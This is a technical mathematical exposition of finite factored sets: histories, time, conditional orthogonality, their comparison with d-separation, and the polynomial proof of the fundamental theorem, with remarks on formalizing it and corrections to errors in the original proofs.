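Two partitions X and Y are orthogonal if h(X) and h(Y) share no factor. X is before Y if h(X) ⊆ h(Y), and strictly before Y if the inclusion is strict. In the example, b₁ and b₂ are orthogonal, both are strictly before XOR, and neither is orthogonal to XOR.

A coarser partition is always before a finer one, because any set of factors that generates the finer one also generates the coarser one. For example, the first bit of a string is coarser than the whole string and is strictly before it. Garrabrant wanted the general result for the predictions of embedded agents.

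The order depends on the factorization as well as on the set. Suppose the factors are b₁ and XOR instead. Then h(XOR) = {XOR} and h(b₂) = {b₁, XOR}, so XOR is strictly before b₂, the reverse of the order under {b₁, b₂}. This is the "grue" example again, with the number and the colour as bits and "grue" as their XOR. A factored set already specifies whether colour or "grue" is basic, and inferring this from data is a separate problem.

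Whether this relation deserves the name "time" is debatable. Suppose a clerk records ten dice rolls and an hour later copies three of them into a summary. With one factor per die, the summary's history contains three of the ten factors in the full record's history, so the summary is strictly before the record. Garrabrant and colleagues justify the name by imagining a process that reveals the values of the factors one after another. If X is before Y, then in any such process X takes on a definite value no later than Y does. The relation therefore concerns when values are settled, and the three rolls were settled no later than the ten. It doesn't depend on when the clerk wrote the values down or which sheet he copied from.

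Garrabrant also defends the name with a theorem that characterizes time through orthogonality. X is before Y if and only if every partition Z orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. One direction is immediate, since a set disjoint from h(Y) is disjoint from every subset of h(Y). For the other, suppose h(X) contains a factor b that is not in h(Y), and let Z = b. If S is nonempty, then h(b) = {b}, so b is orthogonal to Y but not to X.

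### Conditioning on a subset

Conditional orthogonality requires histories that take into account what one already knows. Let E be a subset of S, such as the set of strings in which the bits are equal. Write X|E for the partition of E that results from intersecting each part of X with E and discarding the empty intersections. A set of factors C generates X|E if, for all s and t in E,

χ_C(s, t) is in E and χ_C(s, t) ~_X s.

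This amounts to two requirements. Elements of E that agree on C must lie in the same part of X, as before. In addition, χ_C(E, E) must equal E, which means that mixing two elements of E in this way never produces an element outside E. (Mixing always gives back at least E, because χ_C(s, s) = s.)

The extra condition can fail. Let E = {00, 11} and C = {b₁}. Then χ_C(00, 11) = 01, which is not in E. Without the extra condition, b₁ would have no smallest generating set on E. Both {b₁} and {b₂} would generate it, since the bits are equal in E, but their intersection is empty, and the empty set of factors does not distinguish 00 from 11. With the condition, neither {b₁} nor {b₂} qualifies, and the history of b₁ given E is {b₁, b₂}.

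The proof that generating sets are closed under intersection works for E with one additional check. It applies C's property to the pair χ_D(s, t) and t, so χ_D(s, t) must be in E, which the extra condition guarantees. The history h(X|E) therefore exists.

In the version of the theory by Garrabrant and colleagues, where S is a product, the condition requires E to be the product of its projections onto the coordinates in C and onto the remaining coordinates. For E = {00, 11}, each projection is {0, 1}, and their product is all of S, so E fails the condition. According to *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), the condition reflects a requirement that the factors in C be independent of the other factors given E. Two separate coins are independent, but once someone learns that they match, seeing one reveals the other.

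Now add a third bit, with factor b₃, and let E be the set of strings whose first two bits are equal: 000, 001, 110 and 111. Mixing two strings in E by {b₁} can give a string outside E, but mixing them by {b₃} or by {b₁, b₂} can't. Given E, the first bit has history {b₁, b₂} and the third bit has history {b₃}, because learning that the first two bits match links b₁ and b₂ but doesn't affect b₃.

The same example shows that adding factors to a set that generates a partition given E can produce a set that does not, which never happens in the unconditional case. Here {b₃} generates the third bit given E, but {b₁, b₃} does not, because mixing 000 and 110 by {b₁, b₃} gives 010, which is outside E. Someone formalizing the theory can prove that unions of conditionally generating sets still generate, but not that every superset of a conditionally generating set does.

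X and Y are orthogonal given E if h(X|E) and h(Y|E) share no factor. X and Y are orthogonal given a partition Z if they are orthogonal given every part of Z. The histories in the two-bit example, with b₁ and b₂ as factors, are as follows.

| Partition | No condition | Given XOR = 0, E = {00, 11} | Given first bit = 0, E = {00, 01} |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | {b₁} | {b₁, b₂} | ∅ |
| Second bit | {b₂} | {b₁, b₂} | {b₂} |
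| XOR | {b₁, b₂} | ∅ | {b₂} |

The two bits are orthogonal, but they are not orthogonal given XOR, because their histories are the same when XOR is 0 and, by the same calculation, when it is 1. Conditioning can also shrink a history. Once the first bit is known, its history is empty because it has only one possible value, and XOR depends only on b₂.

X is orthogonal to itself given Y if and only if Y determines X. If Y determines X, then X has a single value on each part of Y, so its history there is empty. Conversely, if X is orthogonal to itself given Y, then its history on each part of Y is disjoint from itself and therefore empty. A partition with an empty history has only one part, so X has a single value on each part of Y.

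### Two lemmas and five properties

Two lemmas describe how histories change under conditioning. In both, X and Y are partitions of the same subset E of S.

*Lemma 1.* If h(X) and h(Y) share no factor, then h(X|y) = h(X) for every part y of Y.

*Lemma 2.* h(X ∨ Y) is the union of h(X) and the histories h(Y|x) for all parts x of X.

By Lemma 1, learning something orthogonal to X leaves the history of X unchanged. Lemma 2 resembles the rule that the probability of two events both occurring is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. For b₁ and XOR on the full set of two-bit strings, it gives {b₁} ∪ {b₂} ∪ {b₂} = {b₁, b₂}.

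*Proof of Lemma 1.* Let H = h(X) and K = h(Y), and let y be a part of Y. Two elements of E that agree on K lie in the same part of Y, and two that agree on H lie in the same part of X.

We first show that H generates X|y. Take s and t in y. Since H generates X, the element χ_H(s, t) is in E and in the same part of X as s. It agrees with t outside H, and therefore on all of K, so it is in the same part of Y as t, which is y. Therefore H generates X|y, so h(X|y) ⊆ H.

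Let G = h(X|y), which lies inside H and so shares no factor with K. We show that G generates X. Take any s and t in E, and fix an element r of y. Let s′ = χ_K(r, s) and t′ = χ_K(r, t). Both are in y because they agree with r on K. Also, s′ agrees with s on H, so it is in the same part of X as s. Since G generates X|y, the element u = χ_G(s′, t′) is in y and in the same part of X as s′, and hence as s.

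Finally, replace u's values on K with those of t. The result, χ_K(t, u), is in E and agrees with u on H, so it is in the same part of X as u. It takes its values on G from s and all its other values from t, which makes it χ_G(s, t). So χ_G(s, t) is in E and in the same part of X as s. This shows that G generates X, and H ⊆ G. ∎

The second half of the proof moves s and t into y by changing factors that don't matter to X, mixes them there, and then undoes the move.

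A similar trick proves Lemma 2. One inclusion holds because any set of factors that generates X ∨ Y also generates X and each Y|x. For the other, suppose first that X has only two parts, x₀ and x₁, and let C = h(X), C₀ = h(Y|x₀) and C₁ = h(Y|x₁). Take s in x₀ and t in E. Overwriting their values on C with those of an element of x₁ moves both into x₁, where they can be mixed by C₁. Restoring s's values on C brings the result back to x₀, where it can be mixed with s by C₀. The final element is χ_{C∪C₀∪C₁}(s, t). Every step stays inside E, and the last puts the element in the same part of X ∨ Y as s. The case of s in x₁ is symmetric. If X has more parts, one applies this argument to each part x, replacing X by {x, E∖x} and Y by the partition that divides x as Y does and leaves E∖x whole. The union of the resulting histories is the one in the lemma.

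With these lemmas, Garrabrant proves five properties of conditional orthogonality. For all partitions X, Y, Z and W of S:

1. **Symmetry.** If X is orthogonal to Y given Z, then Y is orthogonal to X given Z.
2. **Decomposition.** If X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z, then X is orthogonal to Y given Z and to W given Z.
3. **Weak union.** If X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z, then X is orthogonal to Y given Z ∨ W.
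4. **Contraction.** If X is orthogonal to Y given Z, and to W given Z ∨ Y, then X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z.
5. **Composition.** If X is orthogonal to Y given Z, and to W given Z, then X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z.

Apart from minor differences in wording, the first four properties define what researchers on conditional independence call a semigraphoid, and the fifth makes it compositional. Symmetry is obvious. Decomposition and composition hold because the history of Y ∨ W given z is the union of the histories of Y and W given z.

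*Proof of weak union.* Every part of Z ∨ W has the form z ∩ w, where z is a part of Z, w is a part of W, and the intersection is nonempty. By assumption, h(X|z) shares no factor with the history of Y ∨ W given z. That history contains h(W|z), so h(X|z) shares no factor with h(W|z) either, and Lemma 1 gives h(X|z∩w) = h(X|z). By Lemma 2, the history of Y ∨ W given z also contains h(Y|z∩w). Hence h(X|z∩w) and h(Y|z∩w) share no factor. ∎

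The proof of contraction uses the same lemmas. By Lemma 2, the history of Y ∨ W given z is the union of h(Y|z) and the histories h(W|y∩z). The first assumption makes h(X|z) disjoint from h(Y|z). By Lemma 1, h(X|z) = h(X|y∩z) whenever y ∩ z is nonempty, so the second assumption makes h(X|z) disjoint from h(W|y∩z).

### Comparison with d-separation

In Pearl's framework, d-separation applies only to the variables in the graph, while conditional orthogonality applies to every partition of S, so one can ask about any variable that is a function of the factors. The user still has to supply S and B first.

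Garrabrant and colleagues call conditional orthogonality "structural independence" and show that it includes d-separation as a special case. They turn a graph into a factored set by creating one factor for each node and each combination of values of the node's parents. Each factor records what the node's value would be if its parents had those values.

If each variable in the earlier chain from rain to wet pavement to slipping is either true or false, the construction gives five binary factors: rain, wet-if-rain, wet-if-dry-weather, slip-if-wet and slip-if-not-wet. The set S therefore has 2⁵ = 32 elements. The rain factor determines which wetness factor applies, and the resulting wetness determines which slipping factor applies. The history of rain has one factor, that of wetness has three, and that of slipping has all five, so rain is strictly before wetness and wetness strictly before slipping.

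Conditioning on the pavement being wet ties the first three factors together and puts no constraint on the other two. Rain's history is then the first three factors and slipping's is only slip-if-wet, so the two are orthogonal. The same holds if the pavement isn't wet, with slip-if-not-wet replacing slip-if-wet. This agrees with d-separation. In general, two sets of nodes are d-separated by a third exactly when the corresponding variables are structurally independent given the third. One node is an ancestor of another exactly when its variable is strictly before the other's.

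The two relations differ when some variables are functions of others. For example, consider a graph in which XOR is a common effect of the two bits and has an arrow to Q, a noisy copy of XOR. Given both bits, XOR has only one possible value, so its history is empty and it is orthogonal to Q. But d-separation never separates two nodes joined by an arrow. The extension called D-separation handles this case because XOR is a function of its parents, but it doesn't handle the earlier example of a list of measurements and its mean.

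The underlying difference is the intersection rule, which prevents any causal graph from matching that example. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the three relations as follows.

| Property | Independence in one distribution | d-separation | Conditional orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, decomposition, weak union, contraction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Composition | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intersection | No | Yes | No |

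The intersection rule already fails for two-bit strings. Let X and Y both be the first bit, and let Z be the whole string. Given Z, everything has a single value, so X is orthogonal to Y. Given Y, X has a single value, so X is orthogonal to Z. The rule would then require X to be orthogonal to Y ∨ Z, but X is not, because Y ∨ Z determines X. The rule fails for any relation that makes a variable with only one possible value independent of everything, once the relation also covers functions of variables.

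Composition fails for probabilistic independence because of numerical coincidences. If two coins are fair, their XOR is independent of each coin separately, but not of the pair. This coincidence doesn't affect conditional orthogonality, since the history of the XOR overlaps with that of each coin. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a slight bias destroys the independence, but they bias the wrong coin. They suppose the first coin shows 0 with probability 51% and conclude that it is no longer independent of the XOR. If the second coin is still fair, the probability that the first coin and the XOR are both 0 is 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.255, which is the product of their separate probabilities, so they remain independent. Biasing the second coin would make them dependent. Nothing else in the paper depends on this error, but a proof assistant would have rejected the claim.

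### What the proofs use

Everything up to this point follows from substitution, case splits on whether a factor belongs to a given set, and the fact that elements are equal if they agree on all factors. Finiteness matters in two places. The history exists because B has finitely many subsets to intersect, and Lemma 2 combines the histories for finitely many parts. Probability distributions and polynomials are not needed until the fundamental theorem.

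If S is a product, as in the version by Garrabrant and colleagues, the chimera function is an if-then-else. Entry b of χ_C(s, t) is entry b of s if b is in C, and entry b of t otherwise. Proving the identities then only requires checking which branch applies. With the 2021 definition, a formalization first has to construct χ_C from the "exactly one element" clause.

Garrabrant's proofs contain a few gaps that a proof assistant would expose. When he proves the basic properties of conditional generation, he cites the equivalence with refinement but leaves out the condition χ_C(E, E) = E. The properties still hold. For example, if C generates Y|E and X is coarser than Y, then C generates X|E, because the missing condition involves only C and E and so holds for X whenever it holds for Y.

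His proof of weak union applies Lemma 1 to z ∩ w for every part w of W, even when z ∩ w is empty, in which case the equality h(X|z∩w) = h(X|z) can be false. For example, if Z and W are both the first bit and X is the second, then choosing different parts for z and w gives ∅ on the left and {b₂} on the right. The conclusion still holds because empty intersections are not parts of Z ∨ W. His proof of contraction does handle the empty case.

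The empty set also needs separate treatment. Its only partition has no parts, so it counts as a factor under the 2021 definition, but it is also the indiscrete partition, so its history is empty. The rule h(b) = {b} therefore fails here, and Garrabrant restricts it to nonempty S. His proof that orthogonality determines time handles empty S in one extra line, because X and Y must then be the same partition.

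## The proof of the fundamental theorem

The fundamental theorem links conditional orthogonality, which depends only on the factored set, to conditional independence, which depends on a probability distribution. Garrabrant proves it by assigning a polynomial to every subset of S and studying how the polynomials factor. Most of the proof manipulates finite sets with the chimera function. Two steps rely on general facts about polynomials, which anyone formalizing the proof has to take from a library or prove.

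### The statement

A probability distribution P on a finite set S gives each element a nonnegative probability, with a total of 1, and gives each subset the sum over its elements. P factorizes over the factored set (S, B) if, for every s in S,

P({s}) = ∏_{b∈B} P([s]_b).

The probability of an element is then the product of the probabilities of the parts that contain it, one part from each factor. For two-bit strings with the bits as factors, P(01) must equal the probability that the first bit is 0 times the probability that the second bit is 1, and likewise for the other strings. A distribution that gives 00 and 11 probability 1/2 each does not factorize, because P(00) is 1/2 but the product is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. It does factorize if the factors are the first bit and the XOR of the two bits, since the first bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the XOR is always 0.

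*Fundamental theorem.* Let (S, B) be a finite factored set, and let X, Y and Z be partitions of S. Then X is orthogonal to Y given Z if and only if, for every distribution P that factorizes over (S, B) and all parts x of X, y of Y and z of Z,

P(x∩z) · P(y∩z) = P(x∩y∩z) · P(z).

If P(z) is positive, dividing both sides by P(z)² gives the usual definition of conditional independence, P(x|z) · P(y|z) = P(x∩y|z). The undivided form also covers P(z) = 0, where both sides are 0.

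### Characteristic polynomials

Take one variable for each part of each factor. The characteristic polynomial of a subset E of S is

Q_E = ∑_{s∈E} ∏_{b∈B} [s]_b,

where [s]_b now stands for the variable that names this part. For two-bit strings, let a₀ and a₁ be the variables for a first bit of 0 and of 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be the variables for the second bit. (From here on, letters with a subscript 0 or 1 are variables, so b₁ no longer names a factor.) The string 01 contributes the term a₀b₁. The whole set has the polynomial

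Q_S = a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁ = (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁),

while the set {00, 11}, on which the bits are equal, has a₀b₀ + a₁b₁. The first polynomial splits into a part about the first bit and a part about the second. The other doesn't split, and this is how the algebra records that learning "the bits are equal" ties them together.

Every term of Q_E contains exactly one variable from each factor, and all coefficients are 1. Different elements of E differ on some factor and therefore give different terms, so Q_E determines E.

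If P factorizes, then replacing each variable in Q_E with the probability of the part it stands for gives P(E). Any equation between characteristic polynomials therefore gives an equation between probabilities that holds in every factorizing distribution.

Garrabrant introduces a variable for every subset of S, although only the parts of factors occur. His proof then relies on the fact that two different factors never share a part, since otherwise one variable would stand for a part of both. Labelling each variable with its factor as well as its part makes that fact unnecessary.

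The proof also uses polynomials in the variables of only some of the factors. For a set C of factors, poly_C(E) is the sum of the distinct terms that remain after deleting the variables of all factors outside C from each term of Q_E. For two-bit strings, if C contains only the first bit, the four terms of Q_S become a₀, a₀, a₁ and a₁, so poly_C(S) = a₀ + a₁. If C is all of B, nothing is deleted and poly_B(E) = Q_E.

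### Products and divisors

*Product rule.* If C and D are disjoint sets of factors, and E and E′ are subsets of S, then

poly_C(E) · poly_D(E′) = poly_{C∪D}(χ_C(E, E′)).

*Proof.* Multiply out the left side. Each product combines the variables of some s in E for the factors in C with the variables of some t in E′ for the factors in D. The element χ_C(s, t) agrees with s on C and with t on D, so this product is a term of the right side. Every term of the right side arises in this way. Different pairs of terms give different products, because the two polynomials on the left have no variable in common and we can read both terms off their product. So each term has coefficient 1 on both sides. ∎

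Say that C splits E if χ_C(E, E) = E, the extra condition in the definition of generation on a subset. If we take D = B∖C and E′ = E, the product rule gives

poly_C(E) · poly_{B∖C}(E) = Q_{χ_C(E, E)}.

Since a characteristic polynomial determines its set, the left side equals Q_E exactly when C splits E.

This describes some ways to factor Q_E. The next result excludes all others, apart from moving a constant from one factor to the other.

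If E is nonempty and a polynomial p divides Q_E, then p = r · poly_C(E) for some number r and some set C of factors.

*Proof.* Let pq = Q_E. Degrees add when polynomials multiply, so a variable in both p and q would have degree at least 2 in Q_E. Every variable in Q_E has degree at most 1, so p and q share no variables. Different pairs of terms from p and q therefore multiply to different monomials, and no products combine or cancel. So each coefficient of p times each coefficient of q is a coefficient of Q_E, and equals 1. All coefficients of p therefore equal some number r, and all coefficients of q equal 1/r.

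Next consider a single factor b. If p contained one of its variables and q another, the product would have a term with two variables from b, but each term of Q_E has only one. So the variables from b that occur in Q_E are all in p or all in q. Let C be the set of factors whose variables are in p. Each term of Q_E is a term of p times a term of q, up to the constants, and the part in p consists of the variables for the factors in C. The terms of p, without the coefficient r, are therefore exactly the terms of poly_C(E). ∎

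The proof shows why a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ doesn't factor. Its only possible divisors, up to a constant, are 1, a₀ + a₁, b₀ + b₁ and the polynomial itself, and (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) has four terms instead of two.

### Irreducible factors

A nonconstant polynomial is irreducible if it is not a product of two nonconstant polynomials. To factor Q_E into irreducible polynomials, call a nonempty set of factors a block of E if it splits E and no smaller nonempty subset of it does. For three-bit strings whose first two bits are equal, the blocks are {first bit, second bit} and {third bit}. With c₀ and c₁ as the variables for the third bit, the characteristic polynomial is

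(a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)(c₀ + c₁).

There is one factor for each block. The general result has three parts, for any nonempty E:

- Every factor in B belongs to exactly one block of E.
- Q_E is the product of the polynomials poly_C(E) over all blocks C.
- Each of these polynomials is irreducible.

*Proof that the blocks partition B.* If C and D split E, so does their intersection, because χ_{C∩D}(s, t) = χ_C(χ_D(s, t), t) stays in E when s and t are in E. If C splits E, so does B∖C, because mixing by B∖C is mixing by C with the two elements swapped. B itself splits E.

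For any b in B, intersect all the splitting sets that contain b. The result, C_b, splits E and contains b. Suppose that some smaller nonempty set D inside C_b also splits E. If D contains b, then C_b was not the smallest splitting set containing b. If D doesn't contain b, then C_b∖D does, and it splits E and is smaller than C_b. Both cases are impossible, so C_b is a block. Two different blocks cannot overlap, since their intersection would be a nonempty splitting set smaller than at least one of them. ∎

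To show closure under intersection, Garrabrant's proof uses the equation χ_{C∩D}(E, E) = χ_C(E, χ_D(E, E)), which is false in general. Let E = {00, 11}, let C contain only the first bit, and let D contain only the second. The left side is E, but the right side is the set of all four two-bit strings. The two sides agree when C and D both split E, but only because both then equal E, which is the claim being proved. Garrabrant seems to have used the pattern of the identity for unions instead of the one for intersections. A proof assistant would reject the line, which can be fixed by using the single identity in the proof above.

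The proof derives the formula for Q_E by induction, applying the product rule to one block at a time. Each block splits E, so it contributes its own polynomial. The induction ends when the blocks handled so far make up all of B.

*Proof of irreducibility.* Let C be a block of E, and suppose that poly_C(E) is a product of two nonconstant polynomials. Both divide Q_E, so they are constant multiples of poly_{C₀}(E) and poly_{C₁}(E) for some sets of factors C₀ and C₁. Comparing variables shows that C₀ and C₁ are nonempty and disjoint, with union C. By the product rule, poly_C(E) is then a constant times poly_C(χ_{C₀}(E, E)). All coefficients in both polynomials are 1, so the two are equal.

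We now show that C₀ splits E. Take s and t in E, and let u = χ_{C₀}(s, t). Since the two polynomials have the same terms, some v in E agrees with u on all of C. Outside C, the element u agrees with t. So u = χ_C(v, t), which is in E because C splits E. But C₀ is a smaller nonempty subset of the block C, so it can't split E. ∎

### Orthogonality as an identity between polynomials

The next lemma, Lemma 3 in Garrabrant's paper, translates orthogonality into algebra. For partitions X, Y and Z of S, the following statements are equivalent:

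1. X is orthogonal to Y given Z.
2. Q_z divides Q_{x∩z} · Q_{y∩z} for all parts x, y and z.
3. Q_z · Q_{x∩y∩z} = Q_{x∩z} · Q_{y∩z} for all parts x, y and z.

Statement 3 implies statement 2 immediately.

*Proof that 1 implies 3.* Fix a part z, let C be the history of X given z, and let D = B∖C. It helps to picture z as a table. The row of an element records its values on C, and its column records its values on D. Since C splits z, every combination of a row that occurs and a column that occurs belongs to z, so the table is a full rectangle. Since C generates X given z, each x∩z consists of entire rows. The history of Y given z lies inside D, so each y∩z consists of entire columns. The set x∩y∩z is where those rows and columns cross. The product rule then gives four equations:

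- Q_z = poly_C(z) · poly_D(z)
- Q_{x∩z} = poly_C(x∩z) · poly_D(z)
- Q_{y∩z} = poly_C(z) · poly_D(y∩z)
- Q_{x∩y∩z} = poly_C(x∩z) · poly_D(y∩z)

Multiply the first by the last, and the second by the third. Both results are the product of the same four polynomials. If x∩z or y∩z is empty, both sides are 0. ∎

*Proof that 2 implies 1.* Suppose statement 2 holds but, for some part z, a factor b belongs to the histories of both X and Y given z. Let C be the block of z that contains b, and let p = poly_C(z). Then p is irreducible and divides Q_z, so it divides Q_{x∩z} · Q_{y∩z} for every x and y.

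If an irreducible polynomial divides a product of two polynomials, it divides at least one of them. So p divides Q_{x∩z} for every x, or it divides Q_{y∩z} for every y. Otherwise we could choose an x and a y for which p divides neither polynomial, although it divides their product. X and Y play symmetric roles, so assume that p divides Q_{x∩z} for every x.

Take an x for which x∩z is nonempty, and write Q_{x∩z} = pq. By the result on divisors, p and q are constant multiples of poly_{C₀}(x∩z) and poly_{C₁}(x∩z) for some C₀ and C₁. An element of x∩z is also an element of z, so comparing the variables that name its parts shows that C₀ = C and C₁ = B∖C. All coefficients of p and Q_{x∩z} are 1, so the constants are 1 too. Therefore

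Q_{x∩z} = poly_C(z) · poly_{B∖C}(x∩z),

and by the product rule the right side is the characteristic polynomial of χ_C(z, x∩z). The two sets are equal, so x∩z does not change when we replace the C-values of its elements with those of any other elements of z. The same is trivially true if x∩z is empty.

Since this holds for every x, the set B∖C generates X given z. The history of X given z therefore lies inside B∖C. But b is in that history and in C, which is a contradiction. ∎

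### Two bits and their XOR

Let X be the first bit and Y the second. With nothing known, take x and y to be "first bit 0" and "second bit 0". The identity in statement 3 becomes

(a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) · a₀b₀ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) · (a₀ + a₁)b₀,

which is true, and the bits are orthogonal. Now condition on XOR, and let z be the part {00, 11} where the bits are equal. The sets x∩z, y∩z and x∩y∩z are all {00}, with polynomial a₀b₀. The identity would require

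(a₀b₀ + a₁b₁) · a₀b₀ = (a₀b₀)²,

but the left side has the extra term a₀a₁b₀b₁. So the bits are not orthogonal given XOR, in agreement with their histories. For two fair coins, every variable has the value 1/2. The left side is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the right side is (1/4)² = 1/16. The extra term is zero only if one of the four probabilities is zero, so the two bits are dependent given that they match unless one of them was certain from the start.

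The polynomials also identify the accidental independence between the first bit and XOR. Nothing is known in this case, x is "first bit 0" and y is "the bits are equal". The difference between the two sides is

a₀(b₀ + b₁) · (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁) − (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) · a₀b₀ = a₀a₁(b₀ + b₁)(b₁ − b₀).

This is not the zero polynomial, but it takes the value 0 whenever b₀ = b₁, that is, when the second coin is fair. A single distribution can therefore satisfy the equation between probabilities even when the equation between polynomials fails, so the theorem has to quantify over all factorizing distributions.

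### From distributions to polynomials

One direction of the theorem now has a one-line proof. If X is orthogonal to Y given Z, then statement 3 of the lemma holds, and substituting probabilities for its variables gives P(z) · P(x∩y∩z) = P(x∩z) · P(y∩z).

For the converse, suppose that the equation between probabilities holds in every factorizing distribution. Fix x, y and z, and let

q = Q_{x∩z} · Q_{y∩z} − Q_{x∩y∩z} · Q_z.

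By assumption, q is 0 whenever its inputs are the probabilities in a factorizing distribution. This doesn't yet prove that q is the zero polynomial, because probabilities satisfy constraints. For example, a₀ + a₁ − 1 is 0 at every distribution but isn't the zero polynomial. We also need q to be 0 at inputs that don't satisfy the constraints.

Choose any positive number f(v) for each variable v, and write Q_E(f) for the value of Q_E at these numbers. Define

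P_f(E) = Q_E(f) / Q_S(f).

This is a probability distribution, and it factorizes. By the product rule, Q_S is the product, over all factors, of the sum of that factor's variables. Dividing by Q_S(f) therefore rescales the numbers for each factor so that they add up to 1. If the numbers for a two-valued factor are 2 and 3, its parts get the probabilities 2/5 and 3/5. Since the equation holds for P_f, multiplying it by Q_S(f)² gives q(f) = 0.

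So q vanishes at all positive inputs, constrained or not, and must be the zero polynomial. Since x, y and z were arbitrary, statement 3 of the lemma holds and X is orthogonal to Y given Z. ∎

The rescaling works because every term of q contains exactly two variables from each factor, counting repetitions. The polynomial a₀ + a₁ − 1 lacks this property because its terms have different degrees. The construction requires S to be nonempty, since otherwise Q_S is 0. If S is empty, there are no parts x, y and z to check, so both sides of the theorem hold vacuously.

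### The two steps that need algebra

The rest of the proof uses only finite sets and sums, and the rule that degrees add when polynomials multiply. That rule holds because a product of nonzero numbers is never zero.

**An irreducible polynomial is prime.** A polynomial is prime if, whenever it divides a product of two polynomials, it divides at least one of them. The second half of the lemma uses this property of p. It needs proof, because irreducible elements can fail to be prime in closely related systems. One such system consists of the polynomials in t that have no term in t itself, such as 1 + t² and t³. Their sums and products have no such term either. In this system t² is irreducible, because it could only split as t · t, and t is excluded. It divides t³ · t³, since t⁶ = t² · t⁴, but it doesn't divide t³, because the quotient would be t.

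For ordinary polynomials in several variables with real coefficients, irreducible polynomials are prime because factorization is unique, as it is for whole numbers. The standard proof of unique factorization adds one variable at a time. It treats a polynomial in n variables as a polynomial in the last variable whose coefficients are polynomials in the others, then uses Gauss's lemma to extend unique factorization from the coefficients to the polynomials in n variables. Although this is undergraduate algebra, it is much longer than anything else in the proof of the fundamental theorem. Formalizing it from scratch could easily take more effort than formalizing factored sets, but Lean's library contains the necessary theory.

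**A polynomial that vanishes at all positive inputs is zero.** Garrabrant justifies this by saying that q is zero on an open subset of inputs, but the proof needs no limits or continuity. A nonzero polynomial in one variable has at most as many roots as its degree, so it can't vanish at infinitely many numbers. The case of several variables follows by induction on their number. Fixing positive values for all but one variable gives a one-variable polynomial that vanishes at all positive inputs, so its coefficients are all 0. Each coefficient is a polynomial in the fixed variables, and the fixed values were arbitrary, so it vanishes at all positive inputs. By induction, each coefficient is the zero polynomial, and so is q.

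The same argument works if the inputs are positive whole numbers, and P_f then has rational probabilities. The coefficients of every characteristic polynomial are 0 or 1. The results on divisors and irreducible factors, the unique factorization of polynomials, and the lemma about orthogonality all hold over the rational numbers with the same proofs. The whole converse can therefore be proved within the rational numbers, and the result is slightly stronger than the theorem states. If X and Y are independent given Z in every factorizing distribution with rational probabilities, then they are orthogonal given Z, and hence independent given Z in every factorizing distribution with real probabilities. A formalization doesn't need measure theory or any other part of analysis.

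For a given factored set, even finitely many distributions are enough. No variable has degree above 2 in q, so three values for each variable suffice in the argument about roots. Rescaling the numbers for a factor doesn't matter, so we can also fix one variable of each factor at 1 and let the others take the values 1, 2 and 3. For two-bit strings this leaves nine distributions, in which each bit is 1 with probability 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4. If the equation holds in all nine, for all parts of X, Y and Z, it holds in every factorizing distribution. The number of distributions to check grows exponentially with the number of variables.

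Garrabrant and colleagues also strengthen the converse by showing that independence throughout any nonempty open set of factorizing distributions implies orthogonality. For example, it is enough for the equation to hold at every factorizing distribution within some small distance of a given one. Their proof follows a straight line from a distribution in the open set to an arbitrary factorizing distribution, changing all the factors at the same rate. Along this line, the difference between the two sides of the equation is a polynomial in the fraction of the distance covered. This polynomial has infinitely many roots near the start, so it is zero everywhere, including at the end.

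### Why the converse costs more

The proof that orthogonality implies independence starts with the history of X given z, a set of factors that lets us write z as a rectangle. The remaining steps are multiplication. Garrabrant and colleagues do the calculation directly with probabilities, without using polynomials. They write P(z) as the probability of the rows times the probability of the columns, and do the same for the other three sets. They call this proof a "straightforward transformation of definitions". A formalization would need little more than the fact that the probability of a rectangle is the product of the probabilities of its sides.

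The converse has to recover the rectangle from equations between numbers. Showing that b is not in the history of X given z requires a set without b that generates X given z, and hence also splits z. Garrabrant's proof gets this set, which does not appear in the equations, from unique factorization. The blocks of z correspond to the irreducible factors of Q_z, and each of these must reappear in the polynomials for X or in the polynomials for Y.

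Matthias Mayer developed a second proof of the converse for the version of the theory based on products. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as more elegant, but still call it the most technical contribution of their paper. The proof deals with single events first, then variables. A factor b is relevant to an event x given z if changing the distribution of b alone can change P(x|z).

Suppose that x and y are independent given z in every factorizing distribution. Let P and P′ be two such distributions that differ only in the factor b and give z positive probability. Their average, (P + P′)/2, also factorizes, because only one factor varies. The equation for independence therefore holds for P, for P′ and for the average. Multiplying out the third equation and cancelling what the other two provide leaves

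(P(x|z) − P′(x|z)) · (P(y|z) − P′(y|z)) = 0.

So this particular change to b leaves the probability of x or that of y unaffected. To show that b is irrelevant to one of them under every change, Mayer notes that if some change affects x, all sufficiently similar changes do too. None of these affects y, and the argument with a straight line and infinitely many roots then extends this to all changes. (The appeal to similar changes is the only place in this step that uses continuity, and algebra could replace it. After clearing denominators, both differences are polynomials in the probabilities of the parts. Their product is the zero polynomial, so one of them is zero.)

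This replaces the step about prime polynomials and requires much less theory. But the proof then has to show that the history of x given z consists of exactly the relevant factors. One inclusion is easy, since a factor outside the history can't affect P(x|z). Garrabrant and colleagues say that the other is "much more difficult", and most of their appendix on the theorem is about it. The main obstacle is showing that the relevant factors split z. They prove that, given z, the relevant factors are independent of the irrelevant ones, and deduce the rectangular shape of z from the set of elements that have positive probability.

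Which proof is easier to formalize depends on whether the library already contains unique factorization for polynomials in several variables. If it does, Garrabrant's proof can cite that result, leaving only the bookkeeping about terms, variables and coefficients. Otherwise, Mayer's proof avoids formalizing this large prerequisite but requires a longer chain of lemmas about distributions.

Garrabrant derived the properties of conditional orthogonality from lemmas about how histories change under conditioning, but neither proof of the theorem uses those lemmas. A formalization can therefore prove the theorem first and then derive all of these properties except composition from the corresponding facts about probabilistic independence, as Garrabrant and colleagues do. Composition needs its own short proof.

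## What the proofs require when the sets are infinite

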